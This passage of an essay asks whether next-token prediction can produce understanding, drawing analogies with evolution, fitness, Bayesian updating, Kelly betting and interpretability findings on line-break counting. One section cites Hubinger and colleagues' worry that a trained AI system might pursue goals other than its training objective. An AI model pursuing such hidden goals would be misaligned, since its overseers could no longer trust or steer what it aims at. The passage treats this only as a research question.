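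Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the part of the vector that stood for 42 characters with the average for another count, and could change whether the model broke the line. When they deleted all six dimensions, the loss rose sharply where the next token was a line break and hardly at all elsewhere. So the model uses the count, which makes it a representation in the full sense.

These findings are consistent with the view that models know only about text, because the length of a line is a fact about text. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that a token predictor merely looks up which tokens tend to follow which. Parts of the mechanism are still unknown, including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines and how it handles words that span more than one token.

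The mechanism also resembles an adaptation in how it fails. The ideal method would add up the probabilities of all possible next words that are too long for the line and use the total as the probability of a line break. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead appears to rely on the length of the most likely word, which is usually good enough.

The character counting can also misfire. Programmers' records of changes to code use "@@" as a marker, and it makes sense to start counting characters from there. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it meant nothing. Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the break properly. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried did much less damage, and most of the harmful ones looked like code. As with taste buds and cookies, a response that was useful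 in the conditions that shaped it continues where it is no longer useful.

The curve may fit only the conditions of training. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares a model's character counts with an idealized helix and finds a decent match between 20 and 150 characters ($R^2$ = 0.69) but a poor one when the range extends to 300 ($R^2$ = 0.18). This may be because lines that long are rare in fixed-width text, or because a helix is the wrong shape for high counts.

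### What an account of assembly leaves out

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber use a dispute in biology to argue that "just next token" is a poor explanation even where it is true. On the gene's-eye view, which George Williams introduced and Richard Dawkins popularized, natural selection acts only on genes. They think the view's appeal comes from a focus on assembly, the idea that explaining how organisms get built from what their parents transmit explains everything.

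Grzankowski, Downes and Forber object that genes have to work together in a genome. Some stretches of DNA, called selfish genetic elements, spread by making extra copies of themselves and can disrupt the genome's ability to make proteins. To understand what happens to these elements, a biologist has to consider both competition between genes and selection for genomes that function. The paper also cites the philosopher David Hull, who distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, whose dealings with the world determine which replicators do well. Genes are replicators and a hawk is an interactor, so a history of copying leaves out how the hawk caught a vole.

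A model produces its answer token by token, but that doesn't explain why it gives one answer and not another. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both work by next-token prediction, so prediction alone can't explain why the baseball model can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but gives useless advice on whisking an egg.

Training on different text explains why the models differ in topic. It doesn't explain whether the baseball model could identify which of two pitchers was older when he threw his no-hitter, if no text it trained on had ever compared them. That depends on whether the model learned the pitchers' birth dates and the dates of the games, and whether it can retrieve and combine them.

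The argument is weaker as a positive case for understanding. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber say that the "just" view omits a network of associations among tokens, but many critics would readily grant that such a network exists. Defenders of the gene's-eye view would also say that their view already allows for genes affecting one another. So the biology shows that an account of how something was assembled can be incomplete, but not that the missing part is understanding. The line-break study is more informative because it identifies the missing part, at least for one small skill.

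### A running model still outputs predictions

The comparison with evolution is imperfect in a way that favours the critic. A person adding 27 and 15 is not reproducing, but a model doing the same sum is still giving probabilities for the next token, as it did in training, at every step until the answer is finished. The critic can therefore connect the model's sums with prediction without mentioning training. In Mayr's terms, "it predicts tokens" looks like a proximate description as well as an ultimate one.

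This is probably the best objection to the whole comparison, and the observation behind it is correct, but it may not justify the word "just". Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues argue that explanations from training need not compete with explanations from understanding. They note that most people accept both psychological and neurological explanations of the same human act. Their point also applies to this description of a running model.

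A model's output is better compared to muscle contraction than to reproduction. Almost everything a nervous system does to the outside world, it does by contracting muscles. Someone who says "forty-two" after careful addition moves the chest, larynx and tongue, and so does someone who guesses. Because people make every remark this way, calling a remark "just contracting muscles" doesn't show whether any thought went into it.

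After a stroke left him almost completely paralysed, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir one letter at a time, blinking when an assistant reading out the alphabet reached the letter he wanted. Nobody doubted that Bauby had thoughts to dictate, but people do doubt this of language models, so his case shows only that complex thought can lie behind output produced one symbol at a time.

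The format imposes some limits. A standard language model performs a fixed number of layers of calculation per token, so it has to spread a long calculation over many tokens. But the model can still represent tokens beyond the next one. In the aluminum prompt, the next token is a line break, yet the model has already represented the word that will follow the break, and its prediction of the break depends on that word.

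The word "prediction" also fits a bit less well once the model is generating text. In training, the model's output could be checked against an actual next token, but when a chatbot answers a new question, there is no next token until the surrounding program picks one.

The objection does have force when the question is whether a model's output is its considered answer. Suppose a base model receives a worksheet by a pupil who always forgets to carry, and the next question is 27 + 15. The best prediction is 32. Even a model that can add should output 32, because the loss rewards matching the text rather than being correct. So it would be naive to treat a base model's output as an assertion. But predicting the pupil's answers to new sums takes something very close to addition without the carrying step, so the output format gives much less reason to doubt that the model can do arithmetic.

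### Capacities and goals

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues used the comparison with evolution to illustrate their worry that a trained system might pursue a goal other than its training objective, as humans pursue many things besides fitness. Their worry is about what a system aims at, whereas the counterexample claim is about what it can do.

*Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates both a goal and a capacity. For a long time, according to the essay, evolution built in fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light. Later it gave animals drives, such as hunger, and left them to find ways to satisfy those drives. Evolution never built in the behaviour of opening a fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. Hunger is the goal here, while knowing that there is cheese in the fridge and that the door opens is a capacity.

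The worry about goals is most serious where the goal conflicts with the original objective. Cookies and contraception are good examples for Hubinger's purpose because people pursue something they want even though it reduces their fitness. The claim about capacities doesn't depend on such a conflict. A hawk can see, and its eyesight also helps it reproduce. Similarly, the line-break mechanism lowers the prediction loss by counting. Showing that everything inside a model serves prediction would therefore be evidence against the idea that it has acquired goals of its own, but not against the idea that it understands something.

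Representing a subject and having goals about it do not imply each other. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, which is at least something like a goal, without any grasp of what heat is. A base model might represent a great deal about politics without having political views, since it will continue a pacifist's speech and a general's speech equally well. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues found nothing that looks like a desire to keep margins tidy.

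The monk is a slightly confusing example because he illustrates both points at once. His celibacy shows that evolution produced someone whose goals can conflict with reproduction. Evolution also produced someone who understands things, since he grasps what a vow is and what he will give up by taking this one. The claim that he is a counterexample depends only on this understanding, so it would still hold if he broke his vow and had many children.

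## How reproductive fitness compares with prediction loss as an objective

Fitness and prediction loss each determine which variations last. In one simplified model of a population, they are the same quantity apart from a sign and a constant. The model's assumptions about offspring, rivals and the environment are often false, so this equivalence supports the comparison between evolution and training less strongly than it seems to.

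### Natural selection as Bayesian updating

Suppose a population consists of several types that breed true, and type $i$ makes up a share $x_i$ of it. If each member of type $i$ leaves $w_i$ offspring on average, the type's share in the next generation is

$$x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i \cdot \frac{w_i}{\bar w}$$

This is the discrete replicator equation, in which $\bar w$ is the average number of offspring across the population. A type's share grows if its members average more than $\bar w$ offspring and shrinks if they average fewer.

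Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, has the same form:

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{P(E)}$$

In Bayes' rule, $P(H_i)$ is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence $E$ is seen, and $P(E \mid H_i)$ is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matched the replicator equation to Bayes' rule term by term. A type's share of the population corresponds to $P(H_i)$, its fitness to $P(E \mid H_i)$, and mean fitness to $P(E)$.

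In a hypothetical desert species, each plant lives for one year and makes ten seeds, some of which grow only in wet years and the rest only in dry years. Three types of the plant are equally common, and wet-year seeds make up 80 percent of the first type's seeds, 50 percent of the second's and 20 percent of the third's. If the year is wet, the three types leave 8, 5 and 2 offspring per plant. The average is 5, so their shares of the population go from a third each to 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133. A forecaster who initially gave equal probability to three hypotheses, which put the chance of a wet year at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, would give them these same probabilities after a wet year. If the next year is dry, the plants' shares become 0.281, 0.439 and 0.281, and the evenly split type becomes the most common.

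### Long-run growth and the prediction loss

Over many years, the number of a type's descendants is a product. Let $\alpha$ be the number of seeds per plant, $e_t$ the weather in year $t$, and $p_i(e_t)$ the share of type $i$'s seeds that suit that weather. A type that starts with $N_0$ plants has $N_T = N_0 \prod_t \alpha\,p_i(e_t)$ after $T$ years. Taking logarithms and dividing by $T$ gives the growth rate:

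$$\frac{1}{T}\log_2\frac{N_T}{N_0} = \log_2 \alpha + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p_i(e_t) = \log_2\alpha - L_i$$

$L_i$ is the prediction loss of a language model, with years in place of tokens. Since every type makes the same number of seeds, the type with the lowest loss ends up with the most descendants. If half the years are wet, the 80 percent type has a loss of 1.32 bits a year and the evenly split type has a loss of 1 bit a year. After a century, the evenly split type would outnumber the other by nearly five billion to one.

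The mathematics comes from Kelly's (1956) analysis of gambling in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. Kelly imagined a gambler who receives unreliable advance word of baseball results over a private wire and can still bet at even money. If the tips are right 60 percent of the time, staking everything on every game maximizes the gambler's expected capital, because a few very lucky runs would pay enormous sums, but a gambler who keeps doing it will go broke with probability one. Capital grows fastest in the long run if the gambler stakes 20 percent each time, which maximizes the expected logarithm of capital. Kelly used the logarithm because the logarithms of successive results add up, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and not because of how much the gambler values money. A gambler who can spread money over every outcome should split it in proportion to the probabilities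 and ignore the posted odds.

Biologists call the plant's version of this strategy bet-hedging. According to *Non-genetic variability* (2020), many plants probably do it, including *Eriophyllum lanosum*, a wildflower of the southwestern United States. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) reports that definite cases in the wild have been hard to identify.

Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, divide the loss into two parts. One is the entropy of the environment, which measures how unpredictable the weather is and is the same for every type. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from a seed mix that doesn't match the real frequencies. With half the years wet, the entropy is 1 bit and the 80 percent type's extra loss is 0.32 bits. A language model's expected loss divides in the same way, into the unpredictability of the text and the mismatch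 between the model's probabilities and those of the text. Bettencourt and colleagues conclude that selection favours the types with the most accurate probabilistic models of their environment.

### What proportional offspring assumes

The result depends on the number of offspring being proportional to probability. In the plant example it is, because a seed of the wrong kind always dies. Bergstrom and Lachmann apply Kelly's reasoning to organisms in *The fitness value of information* and call this "a very special case".

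Suppose instead that a seed of the wrong kind does half as well as one of the right kind, and that 70 percent of years are wet. By Bergstrom and Lachmann's formula, a mixture of seeds is best only when the chance of a wet year is between one third and two thirds. At 70 percent, selection favours the type that makes only wet-year seeds, even though its seed mix, read as a forecast, gives dry years a probability of zero. Its prediction loss therefore becomes infinite in the first dry year.

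Bettencourt and colleagues get around this by inferring the forecast from the offspring instead of the seeds. They define a type's fitness in a given environment as the probability it assigns to that environment, multiplied by a factor that is the same for every type. The all-wet type leaves twice as many offspring in wet years as in dry ones, so by this definition it assigns wet years a probability of two thirds, which is as close to 70 percent as any seed mix can get.

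But the definition doesn't fit a type that does better in all conditions. A mutation that helps a plant use sunlight might double its offspring in wet and dry years alike. Its probabilities would have to be double its rivals' for both kinds of year, so they would add up to 2. Giving each type its own factor for general vigour would fix the sum, but then part of the plant's advantage would have nothing to do with prediction. A language model has no equivalent of general vigour, because its probabilities must add up to 1, so it can raise one only by lowering others.

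The correspondence also holds only for pure selection in infinite populations, without mutation, as Iacovacci (2026) points out in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*. He adds that many processes of proportional growth have the same form without being inferences. For example, three savings accounts with different interest rates obey the replicator equation. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, discovered the correspondence independently of Harper. He calls Bayesian updating an "extra simple case" of the replicator equation, which is a much weaker claim than that evolution is Bayesian.

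### Hawks, doves and rivals

The Bayesian case is simple because the probability a hypothesis gives to the evidence doesn't depend on how many people believe the hypothesis. In evolution, by contrast, a type's fitness often depends on how common the type is, which biologists call frequency dependence.

The standard illustration is a game between two strategies, hawk and dove, within one species. Two animals meet over food that is worth 2 extra offspring. Doves share it and get 1 each. A hawk that meets a dove takes all of it. Two hawks fight, and the winner gains 2 offspring while the loser's injuries leave it with 4 fewer, so hawks that meet each other get −1 on average.

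A rare hawk in a population of doves almost always meets doves and gains 2 each time, so hawks spread. If nearly all the animals are hawks, doves spread instead, because they avoid the fights even though they gain nothing from meeting hawks. The population settles at half hawks and half doves, where both strategies gain 0.5 on average. Which strategy is fitter depends on how common each one is, and selection has left the animals worse off than when they were all doves and gained 1.

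In ordinary pretraining, by contrast, a given setting of the weights has the same loss on a given text regardless of how many other models exist or how good they are. Developers compete for customers, but that competition doesn't change this loss.

Even under frequency dependence, selection can reliably reduce some quantity. Harper proves that near a stable mixture, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that mixture and the current population keeps falling. If the stable mixture is half hawks, the divergence is 0.74 bits when hawks make up 10 percent of the population, and it falls towards zero as they approach half. But nobody can write this objective down without first working out where the population will settle, whereas engineers write down the prediction loss before training starts, without knowing which weights will result. Some populations never settle. Male side-blotched lizards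 come in three throat colours with different mating strategies, each of which does well against one of the others and badly against the third, and their numbers cycle.

### Whether fitness is an objective at all

Fitness can count as an objective even though natural selection has no goal, if an objective is just the quantity by which a process retains some variants over others. A more serious objection is that "fitness" only names whatever reproduces. If the fit are by definition those that left more offspring, then "selection favours the fit" means only that those that left more offspring left more offspring, and evolution would have no criterion to compare with prediction loss.

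The philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty answered this charge in 1979 with the propensity interpretation, which defines fitness as a disposition to leave offspring in a given environment, much as solubility is a disposition to dissolve. The camouflaged moth killed by a falling branch was still fit, just as a sugar cube that never touches water is still soluble. Bettencourt and colleagues call such cases the mismatch problem for definitions that count actual offspring. The disposition has a physical basis, so biologists can investigate it before the offspring arrive. They can measure how easily birds find a moth on dark bark and predict which colour will spread, and the prediction could turn out wrong.

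This seems a good answer to the charge of emptiness, but it doesn't specify what the disposition is a disposition to do. The obvious candidate is expected number of offspring, but that measure can favor a type that will probably die out, just as expected winnings can favor the gambler who stakes everything. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and a type triples in number in good years but dies out in a bad one. It leaves 1.5 offspring per parent on average, more than a type that always leaves 1.2, but it has only about a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten years.

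Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, use a horse race with similar payoffs to argue for long-run growth rate as the measure of fitness. They concede that a different strategy may do better over a limited period. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* gives this point more weight because evolution always acts over finite periods, and it reports wide agreement that long-run growth is not a valid measure of fitness in fluctuating environments. Rivoire and Leibler also observe that a population has no equivalent of an investor who directs money toward a goal. Any quantity that selection maximizes has to emerge from how the population changes, and there may be no such quantity at the population level.

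"Leave descendants" is as short as "predict the next token", but to define fitness, biologists still have to decide over what period to count descendants and how to average. The formula for prediction loss specifies both. It doesn't determine how hard the loss is to reduce, which depends on the text, just as the difficulty of leaving descendants depends on the organism's environment.

### The argument from changing criteria

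Some writers on AI safety argue that evolution keeps changing what it selects for, whereas training keeps its criteria constant. Selection favoured dark moths while the woods were sooty and pale ones after the air cleared. Some bacteria make a toxin and its antidote. While these bacteria are rare, the toxin kills their competitors. Once every survivor carries the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection favours bacteria that have lost the toxin. Making the antidote then wastes energy too, and once enough bacteria have lost it, the toxin gives an advantage again.

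On this view, "evolution optimized for fitness" is misleading shorthand, because fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait at the time. When someone breeds pale moths, pale moths have the highest fitness, but we would naturally say the person is breeding for paleness. The traits that selection favours can change, whereas an engineer who trains a network to classify pictures rewards the same thing throughout training.

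The breeding example is less convincing than it looks. A breeder could have picked dark moths instead, and dark moths would then have been the fitter ones. In the woods, each colour spread because it helped the moths survive and reproduce, which we can reasonably call "fitness". At this level of description, the criterion stayed the same while the traits changed. Training looks much the same if we describe it by traits. Early in pretraining, a model lowers its loss mostly by learning which tokens are common. After that, it has to learn grammar to improve further, and later facts about the subject matter.

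However, improvements in pretraining mostly accumulate, whereas the toxin goes from useful to harmful and back. Training against opponents is somewhat closer to the bacteria's situation. When a program learns Go by playing copies of itself, a trick that beats weak copies stops working once they learn to counter it, although the program always gets its reward for winning.

People usually make this argument about goals. They suggest that humans have so many desires because selection favoured so many things, and that a system trained on one constant criterion might stick to it more reliably. Whether or not that is right, the argument matters much less for capacities, because the same capacity can be useful in different environments. For example, sight helped the predators of moths in both sooty and clean woods.

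### The parallel with reinforcement learning

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber think the comparison between language models and evolution is more than superficial because of a "deep formal connection" between evolution and reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. They describe a learner that picks a response at random. If the response succeeds, the learner increases that response's weight in proportion to the payoff, and so becomes more likely to pick it again. If we replace the weights with population shares and the payoffs with fitness, this becomes a simple model of natural selection.

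The parallel holds for the learner they describe, but that learner is a poor model of pretraining. Their own paper says that language models learn by stochastic gradient descent, which means gradient descent on randomly chosen batches of text. For example, a model predicting the last word of "The cat is on the roof" might give "mat" a probability of 0.5, "roof" 0.3 and "floor" 0.2. With those probabilities, the simple learner would pick "mat" half the time, get no reward and learn nothing from the sentence. In pretraining, a language model's loss depends on the 0.3 it gave to "roof", not on a word it picks, so every pass over the sentence provides a correction. Gradient descent raises the model's internal score for "roof" in proportion to the missing 0.7, and lowers the scores for "mat" and "floor" in proportion to 0.5 and 0.2.

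The simple learner also keeps a separate weight for each response, much as each type of desert plant has its own population count. In a neural network, the same weights contribute to predictions of every kind, so a training step that makes "roof" more likely after "The cat is on the" will also change what the model predicts after "The dog climbed onto the". If prediction training produces understanding, it presumably does so largely through this sharing of weights.

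Harper connects selection to gradient descent without relying on trial and reward. The continuous replicator equation is a "natural gradient", meaning that selection takes the steepest route uphill when we measure distance by how far the population's proportions shift. Ordinary gradient descent measures distance by changes in the weights, so the two processes still generally take different routes.

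Post-training with checkable rewards fits the parallel between evolution and reinforcement learning better, because it makes whole answers more probable when they succeed. Some common methods compare each answer's score with the average for several attempts at the same problem, much as the replicator equation compares each type's fitness with the population mean. But the objection that the objective is too narrow is about pretraining, where the parallel is weakest.

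### What the differences mean for the three claims

The counterexample claim holds despite all of these differences. It requires that natural selection favoured variants only for their effect on reproduction, which is true even though nobody intended it and the useful traits kept changing. It also requires fitness to be more than a name for whatever reproduced, so anyone who makes the claim should accept something like the propensity account.

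The possibility claim is easier to challenge because it assumes that prediction training lacks nothing else that selection needed. Selection may have needed rivals. According to a well-known family of theories, primates became clever largely by outwitting each other, so every improvement raised the standard for the rest. A model in pretraining has no rivals. Its training text is full of people bluffing and bargaining, and predicting what they will write may reward some of the same skills, but the bluffing and bargaining don't become more sophisticated as the model improves.

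The differences weaken the likelihood claim most, at least in the version that rests on evolution. The link with Bayes does not rescue that version. It would make selection a kind of prediction training that has already produced understanding, but it also applies to the desert plant. If wet and dry years come at random, the plant reaches the lowest possible loss by getting a single proportion right, without understanding anything about rain. A low loss requires only as much structure inside the predictor as there is in what it predicts. The case for the likelihood claim therefore has to come from what is in the text, as it did in Chalmers's subway example.

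## The environments: the ancestral world and a body of text

A simple objective can be easy or hard to satisfy, depending on the environment of the organism or model. The desert plant only had to match the proportion of wet years, so selection produced a suitable mix of seeds and nothing more sophisticated. Predicting text can produce understanding only if text is a far richer environment than random rain.

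### Simon's ant and the environmental complexity thesis

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described an ant making its way home across a beach. Its path is twisted and hard to describe, but the ant is only heading for the nest and going round whatever is in the way. The path's complexity comes from the pebbles and ripples of sand. Simon thought human behaviour, too, looks complicated largely because people's surroundings are.

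The ant is an awkward example for anyone defending language models, because it stays simple. A critic could say that a model is equally simple and that its output is complex only because the user's text is. The defence works only if some of the environment's complexity ends up inside the system.

But the beach is only the ant's current environment. It corresponds to the prompt, which the machine-learning researcher Max Vladymyrov calls the model's "informational environment". The training text corresponds to the conditions in which the ant's ancestors lived, and those conditions shaped what the ant can do. Desert ants, for example, keep a running estimate of the distance and direction of their nest, so they can walk almost straight back after a winding search for food.

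In *Naturalism and teleology* (2012), a chapter of a book first published in 1996, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposes a general version of this idea. According to his environmental complexity thesis, cognition exists to help an agent cope with a complex environment. A review in Times Higher Education noted that he wants to explain why a basic set of mental tools exists, and that his thesis doesn't depend on any theory of how they work. In Mayr's terms, it is an ultimate explanation. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a variation that explains both complex behaviour and complex mechanisms as ways of responding well to a variable environment. Simon's ant has complex behaviour but a fairly simple mechanism.

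In *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, Pamela Lyon finds support for the thesis even in bacteria. Microbiologists already treat the number of signalling proteins encoded in a bacterium's genome as a sign of how complex its surroundings are. Lyon warns, though, that this number alone isn't always a reliable guide to the complexity of the bacterium's behaviour.

Complexity is useless to an organism unless it contains some pattern. In *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, Turner, Morgan and Griffiths contrast the environmental complexity hypothesis with signal detection theory, which holds that cognition uses biases to exploit regularities in the environment. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle usually flees when there is no fox, but the bias helps it survive because foxes cause some of the rustles.

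The thesis also doesn't imply that a complex environment will produce cognition. Grass grows in the same meadow as the rabbit but can reproduce without detecting foxes. How complex an environment is for an organism depends on which parts of it affect the organism's success. Prediction loss is unusual because it counts every token in the text, so a model can't do well by ignoring whole subjects.

### What makes an environment rich

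Text is richer than the ancestral world in variety but much poorer in physical detail. An animal repeatedly faces a fairly limited range of situations, such as finding food and avoiding predators, while a large corpus covers tax law, cake recipes, knot theory and thousands of other subjects. But nobody ever writes down most of the physical detail in an animal's surroundings.

Environments also differ in how much depends on hidden causes. A rustle, for example, could be the wind or a fox. If an animal could sense everything that mattered, it could get by with fixed responses, so hidden causes are a large part of why an internal model is useful. Text has many hidden causes because its words depend on events that it only partly describes. The next line of a witness statement, for example, depends on what happened in the street. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* similarly says that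 accurate prediction requires predicting "the complicated and messy world behind the text". However, some hidden causes never affect the text, and a model can't learn to tell those apart by training on it.

As organisms improve, their rivals can adapt and make the environment harder. If foxes become better at stalking, rabbits need better hearing, which favours quieter foxes. A fixed corpus does not change in response to the model trained on it.

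Finally, mistakes can have very different consequences in the two environments. A rabbit that mistakes the sound of a fox for the wind may have no more offspring. A model that mispredicts a word in training gets a small correction, and the text continues unchanged. The model can therefore learn from billions of mistakes, whereas a rabbit killed by its mistake can't learn from it. But prediction loss doesn't measure the harm a mistake would do. A wrong digit in a drug dose adds no more to the loss than a misplaced comma if the model gave the correct token the same probability in both cases.

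### Rough ground and larger worlds

Researchers can test how much the environment contributes by changing it while keeping the objective fixed. In an earlier experiment of this kind, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, evolved simulated bodies made of a round head and up to ten limbs. Each run began with 576 random bodies. Each body had 5 million steps to learn to move, using a neural network with random initial weights. A program then repeatedly picked four bodies, copied the best one with a mutation, such as an extra limb, and had the copy learn from scratch. Each run covered about 4,000 bodies.

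Some populations evolved on flat ground and others on terrain with hills, steps and rubble. In both, selection depended only on how well a body moved forward. Gupta and colleagues then had the ten best bodies from each environment learn eight new tasks, again with random starting weights. Bodies from rough ground did better than bodies from flat ground on five of the six tasks that tested agility or stability, and about as well on the two that involved moving an object. A third environment, in which bodies had to push a box across rough ground, produced bodies that beat the flat-ground ones on seven of the eight tasks. This result is harder to attribute to the environment alone because pushing the box had its own reward, so the objective had changed too.

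The gaps widened when the bodies had only a fifth of the time to learn the new tasks. Rough ground had therefore produced bodies that were better for tasks in general, although nobody had selected for that. These bodies were more stable and used less energy. The experiment couldn't have produced inherited knowledge, since every network started from random weights.

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) let the networks themselves evolve. Their simulated creatures live on a grid and need water, energy and a material called biomass. A creature that collects enough can copy itself with slightly altered weights. The creatures have no reward or target beyond surviving and reproducing. The largest populations exceed 60,000.

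In one world, a beach, the early creatures sometimes wander inland, fail to find their way back to the water and die. Their biomass stays where they fell, until most of the world's biomass is on dry land and the population in the water is starving. Creatures without a compass sense usually die out, but some lineages with one evolve to walk inland to feed and then return to the water, and they can clear the beach within tens of thousands of steps. The failures of earlier creatures changed the environment in a way that favoured a new behaviour, which can't happen with a fixed corpus.

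This behaviour appeared in every run with a compass on grids of 256 by 256 or larger, and less reliably on smaller ones. In another world, sighted creatures attacked others less often than blind ones did, but killed their target about 75 percent of the time. Bejjani and colleagues conclude that larger and richer environments help complex behaviour emerge. But their larger worlds also started with more creatures, so the benefit may have come partly from selection having more mutants to work with. The behaviours are also far from human understanding. The networks have no memory, so they can't keep track of anything they aren't currently sensing.

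### A corpus that people wrote

Hussain and colleagues concede that the ancestral world may have been richer than online text. They add that competition for resources, together with a complex enough nervous system, may have led to instrumental objectives that favour cognition more than token prediction does. An instrumental objective is one that serves another, as finding food serves reproduction.

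They reply that a model can pick up such objectives from the people who wrote the text, because representing those objectives improves its predictions. They cite research in which predicting human writing made models' representations more similar to those in human brains. This is suggestive, but the similarity might have little to do with motives. A model can also represent a motive without sharing it, just as it could predict a hungry person's diary entry about missing dinner without being hungry itself.

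The two environments also differ in a more basic way than in richness. When selection produced the first animals that understood anything, there were no understanding minds to copy. A text corpus is written by such minds, and it contains a good deal of their reasoning as well as their conclusions, in proofs, repair manuals and arguments where one person points out another's mistake.

This helps answer the earlier objection to the possibility claim, that selection may have needed something prediction training lacks, such as rivals or real danger. Perhaps animals evolved an understanding of predators only because predators threatened them. A model doesn't have to repeat that history if the result is already in the text. A field guide to lions reflects its author's understanding of how they hunt, so a model can reduce its loss by capturing some of that understanding.

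But the more the training depends on minds that already exist, the less evolution is a precedent for it. Evolution shows that understanding can arise where there was none before, whereas prediction training, if it worked, would transfer or rebuild understanding that people already have. This difference also makes fluent answers weaker evidence of understanding. Betty the crow bent a wire into a hook to get a bucket out of a tube, and she had no explanation from another crow to repeat. A language model that describes how to get the bucket out may be drawing on hundreds of descriptions by people. It may still understand the problem, but its answer alone is much weaker evidence of that than Betty's hook.

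### Sutton's charge of imitation

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a similar criticism in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel suggested that a system would need a world model to emulate trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton answered that mimicking people who have a model of the world isn't the same as having one. In his view, language models can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen.

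The contrast is less sharp than Sutton makes it. Plenty of text records what happened, including match results, laboratory notes and the output of computer programs. In a harbour's log of water levels, the next number depends on the moon, not on anybody's opinion. But he is right about a great deal of other text, which depends on what its author believed. For a medical book from 1750, the best prediction of the recommended treatment may well be bloodletting. A model might represent both what the physician believed and what would have happened to the patient, but the loss rewards representing the patient's outcome only where that helps predict some text.

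Sutton also argued that language models have no ground truth, because nothing defines the right thing to say. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, and someone who predicts an event can see whether it happens. When Patel objected that next-token prediction works the same way, Sutton replied that a token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response. His reply describes a chatbot in use much better than a base model in training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token and its weights change when the prediction is wrong, so it does have a ground truth, but one about what somebody wrote.

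After training, the weights normally stay fixed, so Sutton has a point when he says a surprise doesn't change the model. Patel pointed out that a model can still detect partway through a mathematics problem that its approach is failing and try another. Sutton treats mathematics as a special case, because a system can calculate the consequences of its assumptions there, whereas it has to learn about the physical world by seeing what happens.

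They also disagreed about how much people learn by imitation. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic. The process has too many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders and perhaps improve a detail or two. Sutton accepted the account but called imitation a small addition to trial and error and learning by prediction, both of which people share with other animals. He thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

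Henrich's hunters at least show that imitation and understanding are compatible, since someone who learned from elders can know a great deal about seals. They are weaker evidence that a system with only text can understand, because a young hunter has already spent years moving in the world and seeing what happens.

Sutton's most testable claim is about generalisation, which here means doing well on problems that weren't in the training data. He said that if many solutions fit the data and only some work on new problems, nothing in gradient descent will favour the ones that do. In his view, networks that generalise well do so because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. If he is right, a model could copy an enormous number of human answers without acquiring the methods behind them.

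### When a transformer stops recalling and starts solving

Two years earlier, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) had reported an experiment that bears on this claim. They trained transformers on a problem much like working out a shop's prices from its receipts. Suppose a shop sells eight goods at unstated prices, and each receipt lists the quantities bought and a slightly inaccurate total. The network is given up to 16 receipts and has to predict each total from the quantities on that receipt and the receipts before it. The network predicted numbers instead of words, so its loss was the squared error.

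In each experiment, the training data came from a fixed number $M$ of shops, with fresh receipts every time. One way to do well is to memorise all $M$ price lists and work out which shop the receipts came from. If $\mathbf{w}^{(i)}$ is the price list of shop $i$, and receipt $j$ has quantities $\mathbf{x}_j$ and total $y_j$, the ideal memoriser estimates the prices as

$$\hat{\mathbf w}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,\mathbf w^{(i)},\qquad \pi_i\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-\mathbf w^{(i)}\!\cdot\mathbf x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

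where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors in the totals. Shops whose prices fit the receipts badly get almost no weight. The alternative is to calculate the prices from the receipts alone, by a standard method called ridge regression:

$$\hat{\mathbf w}=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}\mathbf y$$

$X$ holds the quantities from all the receipts so far, $\mathbf y$ holds the totals and $I$ is the identity matrix. This formula contains no price lists, so it works equally well in a shop that never appeared in training. But the memoriser has the lowest possible loss on the training shops, so the objective favours it no matter how many training shops there are.

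With up to about 64 shops, the network behaved like the memoriser and did badly in new shops. With more shops, it moved towards the general method. Raventós and colleagues then gave it more receipts from the same shops. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 shops, the extra data pushed the network towards memorising and made it worse in new shops. Above the threshold, the extra data made it better in new shops, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. A smaller network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 shops, and training it for four times as long didn't move the threshold.

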